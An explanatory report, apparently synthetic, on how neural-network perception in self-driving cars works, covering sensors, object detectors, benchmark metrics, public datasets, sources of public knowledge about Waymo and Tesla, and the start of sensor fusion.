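# Deep learning perception in self-driving cars and what is publicly known about it

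## What does a self-driving car's perception system do, and how can outsiders know how it works?

To steer, brake and accelerate, a self-driving car's computer needs a constantly updated description of the road, including where the lanes go, which ground is clear, and what else is moving and how fast. The sensors and software that produce this description make up the car's perception system. Most of the software consists of neural networks, which are trained on examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. The best-known American developers are Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, and Tesla, which sells cars that can drive themselves under the owner's supervision. Neither company publishes the networks in its cars, so outsiders rely on company posts, research papers, government files and tests, which vary a good deal in what they can prove.

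### One scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 17 mph when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it travels another three-quarters of a metre for every tenth of a second before it starts to brake.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical way of dividing up the work in between. First, cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and radar take readings many times a second. The earliest trace of the pedestrian may be a strip of coat in one camera image and a few laser echoes beside the van's bumper. Meanwhile, a localization program works out where the car is, often by matching the readings to a detailed map.

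Detection identifies objects in the sensor readings. A neural network draws a bounding box, either a rectangle or a 3D cuboid, around the pedestrian and gives it a category and a confidence score. Tracking then links detections from successive moments, so the system treats a box slightly to the left of the last one as the same person moving left. It estimates her speed and direction from these linked detections, which requires more than one camera frame.

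Prediction forecasts where she'll be over the next few seconds. She may stop at the edge of the van and look, or keep going. Planning chooses a path and speed that are safe in either case, which here means braking hard. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Then the cycle repeats with new sensor readings.

If detection misses the pedestrian for several frames, no later stage can make up the lost distance. Before she appears, the perception system should also mark the stretch of road hidden by the van as unseen, so that the planner can slow down early.

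A modern car need not have a separate program for each of these stages. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the industry once built separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights; Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models. Some developers go further with end-to-end training, which uses errors in the driving output to adjust every part of the network, back to the sensor input. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns, however, that the term "end-to-end" is used in several senses and that such systems can still have considerable internal structure.

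### What each sensor measures

Cameras record fine detail and colour, so only they can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a pixel records the direction light came from, not how far it travelled, so software has to estimate distance. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how the camera-guided Mercedes sedans that Ernst Dickmanns built in 1994 judged distance by comparing frames taken at different times. They failed when another car cut in sharply, because they needed several frames to work out where it was. Today's networks still have to estimate depth, though they do it far better. Cameras also depend on the available light. Glare can blind them, and Miller notes that headlights at night help most with reflective objects such as road signs and least with pedestrians in dark clothes.

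Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of light and timing their echoes. If a pulse returns after time *t*, the object is at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so the echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second. Many pulses together give a cloud of 3D points, by day or night, but without colour. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, which shortens the range and leaves fewer points in the cloud, and that very absorbent surfaces may return no echo. Sources differ on how much bad weather affects lidar. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates lidar "poor" in adverse weather, as it does cameras. Waymo (2026), introducing its sixth generation of sensors, states that upgrades help its lidar penetrate weather and heavy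 road spray. Both may well be right, since the survey grades a class of sensor and Waymo describes its own product, but Waymo gives no measurement that would settle the question.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance, angle and speed. It gets speed directly from the shift in the echo's frequency, without comparing frames. Darkness doesn't affect it, and fog has little effect. However, its picture is coarse, and *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists weak reflections from pedestrians among its drawbacks. Waves that bounce off a wall on their way back can also produce a "ghost", a target that isn't there. Possenti and colleagues point out that dirt building up on the sensor's cover weakens the signal, so the same review slightly overstates radar's reliability when it describes it as unaffected by weather.

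### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation. For a camera image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on through dozens of layers. The final outputs are the network's answer, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian" in a certain box. A large network has millions or billions of weights, which engineers do not set by hand.

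Training sets them. People, or other programs, label a great many recorded scenes, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The network processes a scene, and a formula called the loss, *L*, turns the gap between its output and the label into a single number. Backpropagation works backwards from that number through the layers and computes, for each weight *w*, how much a small change in *w* would raise or lower the loss. The weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

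*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. After enough repetitions the outputs match the labels closely and, if the examples were varied enough, they are also correct on new scenes. If the training set has few examples of children stepping out between cars, the outputs may be wrong when that happens on the road.

A convolutional network applies one small grid of weights, often three by three, at every position in an image, so weights that respond to an edge can detect it anywhere in the image. Successive layers combine edges into outlines, and outlines into parts such as legs or wheels. Miller dates the deep learning era in computer vision to 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. By 2016, engineers at the chip company NVIDIA had trained a convolutional network to steer a car from camera images alone.

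A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as patches of an image or moments in time. In a step called attention, it computes how much weight each piece should give every other piece. It then uses those weights to mix information from the other pieces into each one. If a van hides most of a pedestrian, the transformer can combine a foot below the bumper, a head above the bonnet and readings from half a second ago to detect one person.

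### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

A car depends more on its perception system when no human is supervising. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, which this report calls driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems, or ADS. They do the whole driving task within set conditions without human supervision, although at Level 3 someone must be ready to take over on request. If a driver-assistance system misses the pedestrian by the van, the driver is supposed to brake, but Waymo's taxis, which are Level 4, have no driver to do so.

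SAE assigns levels by the role the design gives each party, not by how well they perform it. A driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. The level therefore doesn't measure how good the perception is. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can carry out the entire driving task from start to destination. It is still driver assistance because a human must watch throughout. (They use the industry's term "L2++", which isn't on SAE's scale.) The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies have sometimes confused the categories, filing driver-assistance crashes as ADS crashes and the reverse.

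### Where public knowledge comes from

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company posts and talks | What the company chooses to state about its own system | Whatever the company left out |
| Research papers | That a method works on a particular dataset or prototype | Whether any car on the road uses it |
| Patents | That a company thought an idea worth protecting, and when | Whether the company ever built it |
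| Chip presentations | How much computing a car carries, and so how large a network could run | Which networks do run |
| Recall reports | A behaviour that the company accepts as a safety defect, and how many vehicles have it | Often the cause inside the software, and whether the fix works |
| Crash investigations | What happened in one crash, from recordings and records | How common the fault is |
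| Regulators' letters | What an agency suspects and wants to know | The answers, where the company claims confidentiality |
| Court records | Internal documents and sworn testimony | How later software versions behave |
| Open code | The design itself, and its response to any input a tester likes | How closed systems work |
| Outside tests | How one version behaves under chosen conditions | Why it behaves that way |

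Of these sources, company posts give the most detail about design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) names the main parts of its model and what passes between them, which nobody could work out from watching the cars. But Waymo chose what to include and when to publish it. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) described the post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. Company posts also contain marketing language. Waymo wrote of "centimeter-scale" range accuracy for its lidar in February 2026 and of "millimeter precision" in August. These claims don't directly contradict each other, because accuracy and precision are different quantities, but neither post describes a test. Talks may add little. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of conference slides by the company's head of machine-learning platform,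 includes a model diagram with the same three main blocks as the 2025 post, under the words "Confidential and proprietary".

Government files are better sources on what went wrong, but they don't always identify the cause. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall of 3,871 systems whose software may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. The fault could originate in perception, mapping or planning. A recall also doesn't establish whether the remedy worked. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo about its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. Eleven months later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, which is an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked.

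Outsiders can run experiments on open driving software that they can't run on closed software such as Waymo's. Possenti and colleagues cite one team that ran OpenPilot, an open driver-assistance program, in a simulator and corrupted its camera images, and another that fed noise and silent sensor failures into a setup built on Autoware, an open self-driving program.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 resembles the scene with the van, and three organisations have written about it. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near a school and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front, into the path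 of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected her "immediately" as she began to emerge, which street video cannot show. Waymo puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and calculates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the human driver's impact would have had more than five times the energy, because impact energy grows with the square of speed.

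NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the investigation. Waymo's comparison seems to begin when the child comes into view, so it can't show whether the car was cautious enough in the seconds before. NHTSA says the SUV was double-parked, while the NTSB, working from video, says it was waiting in the queue.

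From here on, this report uses four labels for claims about how a system works. *Stated for the deployed system* means that the company has told the public or an authority that its cars work this way, as Waymo did when it said that one network merges camera, lidar and radar data. *Shown in research* means that a prototype works this way, such as a network that tolerates the failure of a sensor. *Inferred* means that the claim rests on an outsider's reasoning. For example, radar probably wasn't the first sensor to detect the girl in Santa Monica, because pedestrians reflect radar weakly and she was next to a large metal vehicle. *Unknown* covers the rest, including which sensor did detect her first and how long the software took to classify her. A statement about a deployed system applies only to the version it describes. The car in Santa Monica ran Waymo's fifth-generation system, so the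 sixth-generation sensors that the company presented a few weeks later don't show what that car could measure.

### Two kinds of opacity

Some of what is unknown is unknown because a company keeps it secret. Some of it the company may not know either. Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, drew this distinction in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, separating deliberate corporate or state secrecy from an opacity that arises from machine learning itself. (She also counted technical illiteracy as a form of its own.)

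Publishing a network would end the secrecy around it, but the network would still be hard to understand. A reader with every weight would have a very long list of numbers and no statement of what makes a shape a pedestrian. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists this opacity among the hazards of neural networks in driving perception because it limits what both developers and users can understand and verify. The paper attributes the problem partly to poor documentation and tools, which a company could fix, and partly to the statistical nature of the networks, which it could not. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that even highly accurate networks may not follow the correct logic. For example, a network might recognise pedestrians partly by the crossing stripes under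 their feet, score well on ordinary streets, and do worse at recognising a child in the road where there is no crossing.

Waymo acknowledges that decisions in a pure end-to-end system are hard to understand. It says its cars have a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Such a check can stop a bad manoeuvre even if no one understands the network that proposed it. It is harder to tell whether the layer would also detect a pedestrian the perception system had missed. Waymo calls the layer independent but also writes that the objects its main model produces make safety validation possible, and how much the layer relies on them is unknown.

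## How do neural networks find objects in camera images and lidar data?

A detector is the neural network that adds objects, such as pedestrians, to the car's description of the road by drawing and scoring bounding boxes. Waymo and Tesla keep the detectors in their cars secret, but published research describes many others in full, including some by Waymo engineers.

### From pixels to boxes

The first deep-learning detectors were slow because they cut candidate regions out of a photograph and ran a convolutional network on each one, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *DETR3D* (2021). Later detectors process the whole image once. Most of the computation happens in the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into general features. It outputs a grid called a feature map, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image.

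A bus may fill half the picture and a distant child only a few dozen pixels, so one grid isn't enough. The DETR3D network therefore computes four feature maps, at 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the image's width and height. For an image 1,600 pixels wide, the finest map has 200 columns and the coarsest has 25. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall spans five rows of the finest map but less than one row of the coarsest, which is better suited to large objects such as the bus.

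The last part of the network, the head, outputs a score for every class in each cell, plus a few numbers that define a box. Many heads start from anchors, which are template boxes of typical size, and output only a correction to the template. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, borrowed such a head from an image detector for their lidar network. Their pedestrian anchor is 0.6 metres wide, 0.8 metres long and 1.73 metres tall. If the labelled pedestrian has width *w* and the anchor has width *w*ₐ, the correct output for width is log(*w*/*w*ₐ), which is zero when the two widths are equal.

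Training needs a loss that covers both kinds of output. For the box, the loss grows with the gap between the network's correction and the right one. The class scores are harder to train, because nearly all cells contain only road, sky or buildings, and thousands of easy background cells could swamp the few that contain a person. Lang and colleagues use a formula called focal loss, which with their settings is

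*L* = −0.25 (1 − *p*)² log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At *p* = 0.9 the factor (1 − *p*)² is 0.01, and at *p* = 0.1 it is 0.81. A plain logarithm would make the second answer about 22 times as costly as the first. Focal loss makes it almost 1,800 times as costly, so the weights change mainly in response to what the network still gets wrong.

A trained head usually outputs several boxes for the same pedestrian, since neighbouring cells all contain part of her. To remove the duplicates, a program needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

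IoU = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

Suppose two boxes seen from above are each 4 metres by 2, the size of a small car, and one is shifted lengthwise by 1 metre from the other. They share 3 × 2 = 6 square metres and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 square metres, so the IoU is 6 / 10 = 0.6.

The standard clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Lang and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, which would delete the lower-scoring of the two car boxes. Deleting overlapping boxes is fairly safe in a top-down view, because two solid objects can't occupy the same ground. It is riskier in a camera image, where the box around a child walking in front of a parent may heavily overlap the parent's, and the program may delete a correct detection as a duplicate.

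### Detectors with a fixed set of queries

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that needs neither anchors nor clean-up. DETR uses an ordinary backbone followed by a transformer with 100 object queries. Each query is a list of learned numbers that acts as a slot for one possible object. Through attention, it draws information from the image features and the other queries, then produces either one box with a class or the answer "no object". As *MDETR* (2021) points out, the number of queries caps how many objects the network can detect at once.

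The absence of duplicates comes from the training method. For each image, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one query, choosing the pairing *σ* that minimises the total cost

Σᵢ *C*(label *i*, prediction *σ*(*i*))

The cost *C* falls as the predicted probability of the right class rises, and it grows with the difference between the predicted and labelled boxes. Unmatched queries should output "no object", so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error, however well it fits. Carion and colleagues checked the result by running standard non-maximum suppression on DETR's output. It improved the boxes from the transformer's first decoding layer, where one query's prediction can't yet depend on the others. After the last layer, it lowered the score slightly because it deleted correct boxes.

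On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, DETR scored about 8 points higher than a conventional detector of the same size on large objects but about 6 points lower on small ones. For driving, the loss on small objects outweighs the gain on large ones, because a small box may be a person 60 metres ahead. DETR also took very long to train. *Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) has since replaced the pairing algorithm with a correspondence that the network learns, which cuts matching time by more than half.

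Wang and colleagues moved the queries into three dimensions. In DETR3D, the network uses each query to predict a point in space where the centre of an object might be. Because the cameras' positions and lenses are known, the program can calculate where that point would appear in each of six images. It reads the image features at those locations, leaving out any camera whose view doesn't include the point, then averages the features and adds the result to the query. After six rounds of this, each query yields a 3D box with a heading and a velocity. The network doesn't have to stitch together a lorry that straddles two images or estimate the depth of every pixel.

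Estimating distance remains the weak point of cameras. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the centres of the matched boxes from DETR3D, a camera-based detector, were off by 64 centimetres on average. Two years earlier, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) had reported an average error of 30 centimetres for the best lidar detector.

### Boxes from a cloud of points

A lidar scan records distances, but as an unordered list of points, dense near the car and sparse far away, rather than the regular grid that a convolutional network expects. VoxelNet divided space into small cubes and ran three-dimensional convolutions over them, which limited it to 4.4 scans a second. A later network, PointPillars, reached 62 scans a second by converting the points into something like an image.

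The network first divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide, each the base of a vertical pillar. About 97 per cent of the pillars in a typical scan are empty, and the network skips them. Each point in the remaining pillars starts with four numbers: its three coordinates and the strength of its reflection. The program adds five more, which give the point's position relative to the average of its pillar's points and to the pillar's centre. A small layer, shared by all the points, turns each point's nine numbers into 64. For each of the 64, the network keeps only the largest value among the pillar's points, so the result doesn't depend on the number or order of the points.

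The network puts these lists back in their places on the ground to form an image with 64 channels instead of three colours. It then processes this image as an image detector would, with a backbone, feature maps at three scales and an anchor head. The image is a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid that is also convenient for combining data from different sensors. A car covers as many grid squares at 60 metres as at 10, though far fewer lidar points land on it.

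Anchors handle turning cars poorly in this view. PointPillars tries each template at only 0 and 90 degrees, and a car halfway through a turn fits neither. Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020) dropped the templates in CenterPoint, the detector they describe in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*. It uses a backbone such as PointPillars' and outputs a heatmap for each class, a grid of values between 0 and 1 that should peak at the centre of each object. In training, the target values fall off smoothly over a small area around each labelled centre, because marking only a single cell would give the network very little to learn from.

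At each peak, CenterPoint's other outputs give a fine correction to the object's position, its height above ground, its length, width and height, its heading (as a sine and a cosine, which avoids a jump between 359 degrees and 0) and its velocity. Estimating velocity requires two successive scans. Lidar often hits only the near side of a car, so there may be no points at its centre. A second stage therefore collects features from the middle of each of the box's four sides and uses them to refine the box and its score. Yin and colleagues found that switching from anchors to centres raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points and that the second stage added another 2.

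*STELLAR*, by Waymo researchers Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes a large detector that takes in lidar, camera, radar and map data and still ends in a heatmap head of this kind. Heatmap detection at Waymo is therefore *shown in research*, but whether the company's taxis use it is *unknown*.

### From detections to tracks

Once a detector has drawn its boxes, a tracker links them from frame to frame into chains called tracks.

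CenterPoint tracks objects by using their estimated velocities to match detections between scans. Suppose scans are a tenth of a second apart and it detects a pedestrian moving left at an estimated 1.5 metres a second. The tracker shifts her centre 15 centimetres to the right, to her estimated position in the previous scan, and looks for the nearest existing track. It adds the detection to that track if the two are close enough and otherwise starts a new one. The tracker keeps an unmatched track moving at its last known velocity for up to three frames, then deletes it.

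At ten scans a second, three frames last 0.3 seconds. If a van hides a pedestrian for longer than that, the system treats the pedestrian as a new object with no history when they reappear. But if the system keeps tracks longer, the car may brake for people who have gone, or the system may attach an old track to the wrong person. Fu, Zou and colleagues (2026) note in *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* that when a system feeds its tracks back into detection, a wrong link degrades the combined features and then the detections that depend on them. A change of category can also break a track, as it did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

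Some newer detectors keep a memory of past objects and forecast where each should be now. Fu and colleagues cite one, MAD, that draws on up to 99 earlier frames and can recover an object from memory when the detector misses it in the current frame.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers score a detector by running it on recordings that people have labelled. A predicted box counts as a hit if it matches a labelled object of the same class closely enough. The two car boxes above have an IoU of 0.6, so the prediction is a hit if the benchmark's minimum is 0.5 and a miss if it is 0.7. Each label can match only one box, so duplicate predictions count as false detections.

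Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Suppose a recording contains ten pedestrians, and the detector outputs eight boxes with a confidence above 0.5, of which six are hits. Precision is then 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. Lowering the confidence limit to 0.2 might give fifteen boxes and nine hits, which raises recall to 0.9 but reduces precision to 0.6. Developers have to choose a limit knowing that a lower one misses fewer people but causes more unnecessary braking.

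Average precision (AP) summarises the whole curve. If *p*(*r*) is the best precision that the detector achieves at recall *r* or higher, then

AP = 100 ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

and mean average precision (mAP) is the average over the classes. An AP of 80 doesn't mean that the detector misses one pedestrian in five, since the number also depends on false detections and on boxes that are slightly out of place. The calculation needs confidence scores to rank the boxes. *On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests a network without the usual confidence scores, which generates its list of objects step by step as a language model generates text, and so has to report precision and recall instead.

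### Two public datasets and the current scores

Much of the published research relies on two sets of recordings. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset. Caesar and colleagues created nuScenes at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

| | Waymo Open Dataset | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
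| Places | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Boston, Singapore |
| Recordings | 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds |
| Sensors | 5 lidars, 5 cameras | 1 lidar, 6 cameras, 5 radars |
| Labelled moments | 10 a second | 2 a second |
| 3D boxes | About 12 million | 1.4 million |
| Classes | Vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign | 23 labelled, 10 scored |
| What counts as a hit | IoU of 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists | Centres within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres, averaged over the four limits |

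The two definitions of a hit, box overlap and centre distance, suit different sensors. If a detector places a car 60 centimetres too far forward, the boxes still overlap by about three quarters. The same error sideways on a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide leaves no overlap. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance partly because overlap would give camera-only detectors a zero for nearly every pedestrian. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that sparse lidar often can't reveal an object's exact extent. Caesar and colleagues also found that switching from overlap to centre distance moved a camera detector ahead of two lidar detectors on bicycles, whose thin frames return few laser echoes.

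Waymo's main ranking uses APH, a version of average precision that weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading. Heading matters because a car needs to know whether a pedestrian at the kerb is facing the road. In results that Li and colleagues compiled, PointPillars' pedestrian score drops from 62.8 to 50.3 when heading is included, while STELLAR's drops only from 81.4 to 78.6.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to five average errors, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing:

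NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

For example, HyperAI's *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes*, a third-party copy of the rankings from November 2025, lists a detector called EA-LSS first. EA-LSS has an mAP of 0.77 and errors that add up to 1.04, so its NDS is (3.85 + 3.96) / 10 = 0.78.

As of May 2026, the highest published test score for a single model on the Waymo Open Dataset was STELLAR's 81.8 APH. Fu and colleagues reached 81.6 with a detector that also uses a 3D reconstruction of the street. Both scores are for the dataset's Level 2 difficulty, which includes every labelled object with at least one lidar point. On the validation scenes, for which older results are available, PointPillars scores 57.8, CenterPoint 70.1 and STELLAR 80.2.

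Wizwand, another third-party list, showed a best nuScenes test mAP of 77.9 in June 2026 but did not name the method. The top entries generally use lidar. *CAM3DNet* (2026), which uses only cameras, reached 57.1 in April, compared with 30.4 for the best camera detector of 2019. Other camera-only methods may score higher, so the remaining gap to lidar may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026) concludes that camera-only methods have closed much of the gap, largely by using information from earlier frames.

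Public benchmark data and a published architecture aren't enough to reproduce the winning detectors. The Waymo Open Dataset contains 6.4 hours of driving, while Li and colleagues trained STELLAR on 169,000 hours of Waymo's private recordings, most of them labelled by another network that had access to future frames. A medium-sized version trained only on the public scenes scored 66.8, about nine points below the 75.7 that the same network scored after two rounds of training on private data.

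The winning detectors may also be too slow to use in a car. Fu and colleagues report that their detector takes 452 milliseconds per scene without optimised code, and a car at 17 mph travels 3.4 metres in that time. Li and colleagues address this problem by training a small network to imitate a large one. The small network was more accurate than when it was trained on human labels alone.

### A distant cone and a nearby child

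Average precision gives every object in a class equal weight. If a test set has 1,000 labelled pedestrians, missing any one of them lowers recall by a thousandth, whether that person is an adult on a pavement 70 metres away or a child 5 metres in front of the bumper. The nuScenes score then averages over classes, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. When cones are the rarer class, missing a cone lowers the score more than missing a pedestrian, and better detection of distant cones might raise it more than better detection of pedestrians.

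The score leaves out some hidden objects. Waymo's Level 2 count excludes an object behind a van if it returns no laser echo, and nuScenes labels objects only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on them. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, which can't find what no sensor has registered, but it means the score doesn't measure performance in the moments before a hidden child steps out from behind a van.

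The nuScenes team later added a measure, PKL, that reflects the consequences of detection errors. As Yin and colleagues describe it, a planning program chooses a route from the detector's output, and PKL measures how far that route departs from the true one. Missing a cone on the far pavement therefore barely affects the score. The result depends on the planner, since a different one might react differently to the same error.

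Average precision also doesn't reflect the order in which misses occur. Misses in consecutive frames aren't independent, because two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same view and the network applies the same weights to both. Whatever caused the first miss (a dark coat, a half-hidden body, an unusual pose) is probably still there for the second. A detector that finds pedestrians in 90 per cent of frames is therefore more likely to miss the same person five times in a row than the one in 100,000 (0.1⁵) that independent misses would give. At the extreme, it could find nine people in every frame and never find the tenth, and its recall would still be 90 per cent. Li and colleagues assume that neighbouring frames are similar when they train their network. They pick one random moment from each ten-second recording, with three earlier frames for context, because neighbouring moments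 add little.

Caesar and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the longest gap in each track, because many brief interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. Of the three detectors they compared, the camera-based one had the shortest gaps, although the best lidar detector had a far higher mAP. A buyer or regulator using mAP alone would have picked a detector more likely to lose track of someone for a long time.

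### Rare and unlisted objects

Some kinds of object appear on the road far more often than others, an imbalance engineers call the long tail. In the nuScenes dataset, the most common class has 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, even though Caesar and colleagues picked scenes with ambulances, animals and other unusual things. One remedy is to show the network the rare examples more often during training, as all the leading entries in the first nuScenes contest did.

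More data helps too. The Waymo Open Dataset has tracks for only 620 cyclists, compared with 23,000 pedestrians and 60,000 vehicles. STELLAR, with its huge private training set, beat the runner-up by 6.3 points on cyclists but only 1.1 on pedestrians and 1.8 on vehicles. Li and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but the most likely explanation is that the private recordings contain many more cyclists. Fu and colleagues also trained on such recordings, and they too made their biggest gain on cyclists.

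That remedy works only for objects on the detector's list of classes. A conventional head has one output per class and none for anything else, so a detector trained only on the Waymo Open Dataset has no output for a dog. Training also treats everything without a label as background, so each unlabelled dog in the recordings trains the network to give low scores to things that look like dogs. Adding a class requires finding and labelling examples, and nobody can do that for every object that might fall off a lorry. Waymo's cars surely use a longer list than the public one, but its contents are *unknown*.

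Open-vocabulary detection replaces the fixed outputs with words. It relies on networks trained on pictures together with their captions, which turn both an image region and a phrase into an embedding, a learned list of numbers. Training pushes the embeddings of matching pictures and phrases together. If *f* is the embedding of a region and *t* that of the phrase "mattress", the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

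*s* = (*f* · *t*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*t*‖)

An engineer can look for a new kind of object by adding a phrase describing it instead of labelling thousands of examples. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) applies this idea to driving. One branch of its network draws 3D boxes around objects of any kind, and another part links the boxes to language. In tests on the Waymo Open Dataset, the network learned without human labels.

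These tests are easier than the main benchmark in one respect, since an IoU of 0.4 is enough to count as a correct detection. They also use the dataset's ordinary classes, because only those have labels to check against. They can show that a network finds cars without training on labelled cars, but not that it would find a mattress. Someone still has to think of a phrase for the object, and the first branch has to draw a box around it before the network can name it. To avoid hitting the mattress, though, the car only needs to detect that something fills the space ahead, which is the idea behind occupancy networks.

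## How are several sensors combined into one model of the scene?

The nuScenes cars carry six cameras, five radars and a lidar, so they record twelve partial views of the street from different positions and in different formats. A planner needs a single description of the scene, and many current networks build it in a bird's-eye view (BEV) grid like the one in PointPillars. Lidar points are easy to place in the grid because each has a 3D position. Camera pixels don't record distance, so the network has to work out where they belong in the grid.

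### Why distance is hard for a camera

If a camera's focal length is *f*, measured in pixels, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height in the image of

*h* = *fH* / *Z*

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre pedestrian 100 metres away is 34 pixels tall. A program can rearrange the formula to estimate the distance, *Z* = *fH*/*h*. If it draws the box one pixel too short, the estimate is 103 metres, and if it draws the box one pixel too tall, the estimate is 97 metres. In general, a one-pixel error moves the estimate by about *Z*²/(*fH*), so the error grows with the square of the distance. At 20 metres the same pedestrian is 170 pixels tall, and a one-pixel error moves the estimate by only 12 centimetres.

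The formula also needs her real height, which the camera doesn't measure. A 1.2-metre child 71 metres away fills the same 34 pixels. The point where her feet meet the road is another clue to her distance, and some early methods used it by projecting the whole image onto ground assumed to be flat. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* that such methods lacked robustness in complex scenes, and the geometry suggests why. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, feet 100 metres away appear 30 pixels below the horizon. If braking tips the car's nose down by a tenth of a degree, the image shifts by 3.5 pixels, which changes the calculated distance by more than 10 metres.

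Lidar measures distance by timing light, so a timing error of a billionth of a second moves a point by 15 centimetres, whether the object is 10 metres away or 100. On vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, the lidar detector PointPillars had an average position error of 14 centimetres, compared with 68 centimetres for a camera-based network called BEVFormer. These averages cover only the vehicles that each detector found. BEVFormer missed many more, so its average probably understates its error relative to PointPillars.

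### Two routes from images to a grid

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, found a way to avoid settling on one distance per pixel. In the "lift" step, their network computes two things for each position in a camera's feature map. One is a list of features, **c**, describing what is there. The other is a set of probabilities, *α*, for distances from 4 to 45 metres in 1-metre steps. The program then places a copy of the features at every distance along the pixel's line of sight, scaled by the probability of that distance:

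**c**(*d*) = *α*(*d*) · **c**

If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to 20 metres and 0.3 to 21 metres, the point at 20 metres gets the features multiplied by 0.7 and the point at 21 metres gets them multiplied by 0.3. When the distance is unclear, the features are spread thinly along the whole line of sight.

The "splat" step drops these points onto the ground. The program uses each camera's known position and lens to calculate where every point lies, and adds up the features that fall into the same cell of a grid with 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide. A convolutional network then processes the grid as if it were an image. ("Shoot" is a planning step that scores template paths across it.)

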